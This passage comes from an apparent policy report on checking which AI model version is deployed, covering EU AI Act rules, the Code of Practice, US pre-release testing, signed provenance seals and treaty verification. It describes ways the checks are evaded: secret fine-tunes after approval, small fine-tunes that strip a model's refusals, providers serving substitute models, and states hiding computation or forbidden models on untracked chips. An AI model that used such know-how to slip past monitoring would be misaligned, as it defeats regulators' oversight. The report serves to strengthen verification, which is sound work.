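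CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, whether the change is substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated. If the retailer only lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, the risks may change although the code and the model stay the same. A hash comparison would detect the new model even if the change isn't legally substantial, but it can't detect the lower cutoff, which the legal test covers.

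CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, also points out that developers can reduce the number of new assessments they need later by describing many future changes in the first one. But a planned change can still affect other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide when to warn staff about a patient. Updating the first program as declared can make the second less accurate, even though nobody has modified the second.

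These duties do not apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. CERRE says that the definition fits general-purpose systems poorly, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with.

The European Commission takes a different approach to general-purpose models, which it set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle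 and never creates a new model.

Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends this high threshold as a way to support innovation, since most companies that adapt a model won't have to meet a developer's obligations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

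Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a fine-tune on one third as much data as the original training uses about one third as much compute. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion to reach one third of the original compute. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens, which could be enough to remove a model's refusals, would use less than a millionth of it.

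The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to write documentation, but it would be a very poor test of whether an earlier safety evaluation still applies. Under these definitions, DeepSeek's April and July versions of V4 Flash would probably count as one model because the original developer made both.

### Versions under the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its safety chapter, led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tunes, tools or safeguards. Before release, the developer has to send the AI Office a Model Report that describes each version on the market and how the versions differ in risk. The report also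 includes the system prompt, which a hash of the weights would not cover.

Developers must update this report when a change materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A secret fine-tune that made a model noticeably more dangerous would therefore breach the Code.

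The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. The Code sets stricter conditions for a model that qualifies for lighter duties because it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known difference that would materially raise it. Benchmark scores alone would not have exposed the modified model at Prime Intellect, and the condition on known differences helps only if somebody knows that the refusals are gone.

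The *Model Documentation Form* in the Code's transparency chapter also has a field called "model authenticity". There the developer gives evidence of where the model comes from, such as a hash if it distributes the model's files, or the endpoint's address if it only offers a service. The developer needs to give this evidence only "where available".

For a closed model, this entry on the form is only a web address, which doesn't identify the weights. For example, the name deepseek-v4-flash has referred to three different models. The form would be far more useful to an auditor if developers of closed models entered the Merkle root of every version, which reveals nothing of practical use about the weights.

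The AI Office and national authorities see this field only if the Office asks for it, and companies that build on the model don't get it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers must update the documentation for new versions and keep the old documents for ten years after release. If these documents included hashes, an investigator could work out years later which version was on the market when something went wrong.

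### Pre-release testing in the United States

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The government would not disclose how the framework works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). There is therefore no public evidence that anyone checks whether the released model is the one the government tested.

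Such a check is important because a developer can do a lot of further training in 30 days, and may have good reasons to, since testing often reveals faults that the developer then fixes. The government could record a hash when it gets access and ask for another on release day. If the hashes differ, it could ask what changed and repeat the tests that the change might affect.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to make independent testing mandatory and to let the government block dangerous deployments. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. If a developer can change a model after approval without telling anyone, it can get around the government's power to block the model, just as it can get around a voluntary test.

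### When the advertised name is false

Consumer law applies even where no AI law does, and it also covers hosting companies. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions, and it presumes that explicit claims matter. A provider that sells access to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-parameter version has made an explicit false claim. Serving a quantized version is less clearly deceptive, because customers may disagree about whether the model's name implies a particular precision.

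EU law has a similar ban on misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content also limits changes during a contract. A company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working as promised only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and it must tell the consumer. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days. But the directive protects consumers, and many customers of model endpoints are businesses, which have to rely on their contracts.

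Both kinds of law mainly concern what customers were led to expect. A provider can often comply by disclosing the change, as Together AI did with quantization. Disclosure does little to protect the people a more dangerous model might harm, since most of them are not customers. A customer who wants a model without refusals may even prefer the substitute.

A customer who goes to court also has to prove the substitution. US federal courts accept a hash as evidence that a copy of digital data matches the original, and since 2017 a qualified person can certify the match in writing instead of testifying. This suits a file comparison, but a statistical test normally needs an expert. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges consider whether others have tested the expert's method and how often it is wrong. An auditor who has never measured how often the test falsely flags honest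 providers with unusual settings could have trouble getting it admitted.

In most US civil cases, the customer must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example of 1,000 endpoints, most of those that failed one test were serving the advertised model, so one failure alone would fall well short of this standard. Even a second failure may not be enough if an unusual system prompt could explain both, so the customer would also want the provider's configuration and logs.

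Those logs may not exist. US federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party had a duty to keep them and destroyed them to deprive the other side of evidence. A provider that never kept logs has usually broken no such duty. A contract or a specific law therefore has to establish the previous section's rule that an auditor counts every missing record as a failure.

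### Signed labels

A signature on each answer would give the customer evidence to show a court. Flores (2026) proposes such signatures in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The provider signs the exact text of the answer together with the provider's name, the model's name, the time, a hash of the request and a random number that the customer chose. A public register lists each provider's keys and the endpoints allowed to serve its models. The design follows the system that lets mail servers check which domain sent an email.

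The random number stops someone from replaying an old answer. The hash of the request reveals whether a reseller changed the prompt on the way. Flores would report a mismatch but not reject the answer because of it, since intermediaries often add instructions for ordinary reasons. A provider can also declare publicly that it signs everything, which makes a missing signature suspicious.

The seal's main limitation, which Flores acknowledges, is that it "is not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation". A provider can run a cheaper model and sign the expensive one's name. The customer then has a lasting record of the false claim, and the provider can't easily deny making it. This deters providers that fear lawsuits, but the customer still needs one of the tests described earlier to find out that the claim is false.

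The seal would be stronger if it identified particular weights. Flores recommends a fixed version name instead of one that the provider reuses for later models. Adding the Merkle root would strengthen the seal more, because a replay check could then show that the signed statement was wrong. The signed answers could also serve as the receipts an auditor needs to find gaps in a provider's log.

The proposal is at a very early stage. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and a single person wrote this one. The IETF's page for its predecessor, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), lists no working group or standards track for it. Flores replaced that version in August 2026 after finding that another project already used the acronym AIDP.

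### Checking another state's models

In an agreement between rival states, the owner of the data centres may be a government that wants to cheat, and no court can order it to open them. Cankaya treats such a state as the covert adversary from the previous section, which weighs the risk of getting caught. It could exploit any tolerance in the checks, for instance by hiding extra computation or messages behind what look like rounding errors. Statistical checks limit how much it can hide but can't eliminate it, so Cankaya argues for bit-exact replay in a treaty.

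*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an influential early paper, proposes that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, for example as a hash, for inspectors to check later. The owner would keep records of each training run to prove how it had produced the weights in the snapshots. States would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Inspectors would see mainly hashes, and the weights would stay with the owner.

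Shavit proposed these logs to detect forbidden training runs, but they could also help check deployed models. The weights on a chip used only to answer requests don't change, so every snapshot should match the approved model. Each chip holds only part of the model, so the evaluator would have to record hashes for the way the owner splits it across chips.

Serving a secret model is harder to detect than training one because it takes far fewer chips. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips and inspectors check the logs of a random sample. If 1,000 chips took part in a forbidden training run, the inspectors need to check about 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a single server with eight chips runs a forbidden model, they need to check about 3,100 for the same chance. One server could be enough for a small group of military hackers, though not for a product with millions of users.

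Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, so that defeating one is not enough to evade verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The paper considers rules such as requiring states to evaluate a powerful model's risks before deploying it widely. Its authors judge that states could eventually verify compliance with such rules, but that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. They also want safeguards against abuse of the monitoring system.

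The layers cover different parts of the problem. A chip's log can provide precise information about the weights, but it relies on trust in the chip's designer, and a state may not trust hardware from a rival's company. A monitoring device on the network cable can come from a different manufacturer. An employee can reveal a hidden server that has no monitor, though this layer is weaker where the government punishes informers.

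In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from the political problem that states may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it. Better checks could therefore make more agreements possible. The paper compares how states could verify several possible agreements, and does not settle on a single design or a single holder of the weights.

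The newest suggestion is to use cryptographic proofs of inference. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees FlashProve as a possible way for regulators to check that a company's chips serve approved models. The developer would keep the weights, and the regulator would need only the cryptographic commitment from the approved evaluation. Anthropic's prototype is still far too slow to cover all traffic. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* said real-time proofs for leading models were increasingly plausible in the coming years. Some groups are also working on proofs of other facts, such as how much computation a training run used.

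A proof about one answer shows which model produced that answer, but not what else the chips did. Suppose a data centre can generate 10 billion tokens a day with the approved model, and its owner supplies proofs for 9 billion. The remaining capacity may have been idle or run another model. Inspectors would need to measure power use or network traffic to find out. Neither the proofs nor these measurements would reveal a data centre the inspectors didn't know about.

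| Proposal | Who holds the reference weights | Main check | How a state might still cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The chips' owner | Hashes of weights logged by chips, plus training records | Tamper with chips, or obtain untracked ones | Several technical problems still open |
| Baker and colleagues | Depends on the rule and the layer | Chip features, separate monitors and people | Defeat several independent layers at once | Many devices not yet built or tested under attack |
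| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Compares several | Depends on the agreement | A study of options, not a finished system |
| Proofs of inference | The developer | A proof that approved weights produced an answer | Run other work without proofs, or on hidden chips | A working prototype, too slow for all traffic |

### Secrecy

Developers object to inspections because anyone who sees the weights could copy or leak them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe a direct conflict between laws that demand transparency and companies' need to protect their models and data. They propose building zero-knowledge proofs into routine model development and operation, so that a company can show, for instance, that it used an approved model without revealing the model itself. They find this practical mainly where the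 proof can arrive some time after the model's answer, as in their example of a financial risk audit.

An inspector can check a model's identity without seeing its weights, by watching a hashing program run on the developer's premises and leaving with only a 32-byte hash. Both sides can examine the program's code beforehand. Finding out what the model can do requires much deeper access for an outside evaluator, which puts more of the developer's secrets at risk. The EU regulation accepts that risk for evaluations and requires appointed experts to keep secrets and maintain security protocols. It also requires the Commission to consider any contract between an expert and the developer in the previous 12 months.

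The objection that checks could expose secrets is stronger between states, because the inspectors may work for the government most interested in stealing the weights. Even the layout of a data centre or the number of requests it handles could be valuable to that government. A replay check would have to run in a facility that both sides trust and that the weights cannot leave. Proofs of inference don't require moving the weights, and would be the natural choice if they came to need little enough computation.

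### Costs and routine updates

The computation needed to check a model's identity depends mostly on how much traffic a regulator wants to cover. Replaying 299 answers is a small burden, even for a small company. Proving every answer with FlashProve would take dozens of times as much computation as running the service. Bit-exact replay may also become less demanding, since Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels it built for V4.

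The EU's strictest rules apply to few companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. Those companies can afford to hash their models. Logging and monitoring costs would be harder for small hosting companies to bear, but outside tests have found many of the mismatches at these companies. Lighter requirements, such as publishing the hash and precision of each model they serve and accepting occasional replay checks, would suit them better.

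Developers have a better case against repeating evaluations, because they update models often and many updates fix faults or make a model safer. If every new hash required weeks of testing, a developer might leave a known fault in place or save up fixes for one large release. The Code is meant to avoid this by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, and by using lighter automated tests between full assessments.

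Critics can object that this lets the developer decide which changes are small, even though small changes to the weights can remove a model's refusals. A regulator could instead require the developer to report every new hash, which takes minutes, on the day it deploys the model, and to state what changed and which earlier evaluation it still relies on. The regulator could then test the model itself with a few hundred harmful requests and a short capability test, and order a full evaluation if the results had changed. Deploying a model whose hash appeared in no report would be a breach whether or not the change was dangerous, so the regulator could investigate without first having to argue that the change was substantial.
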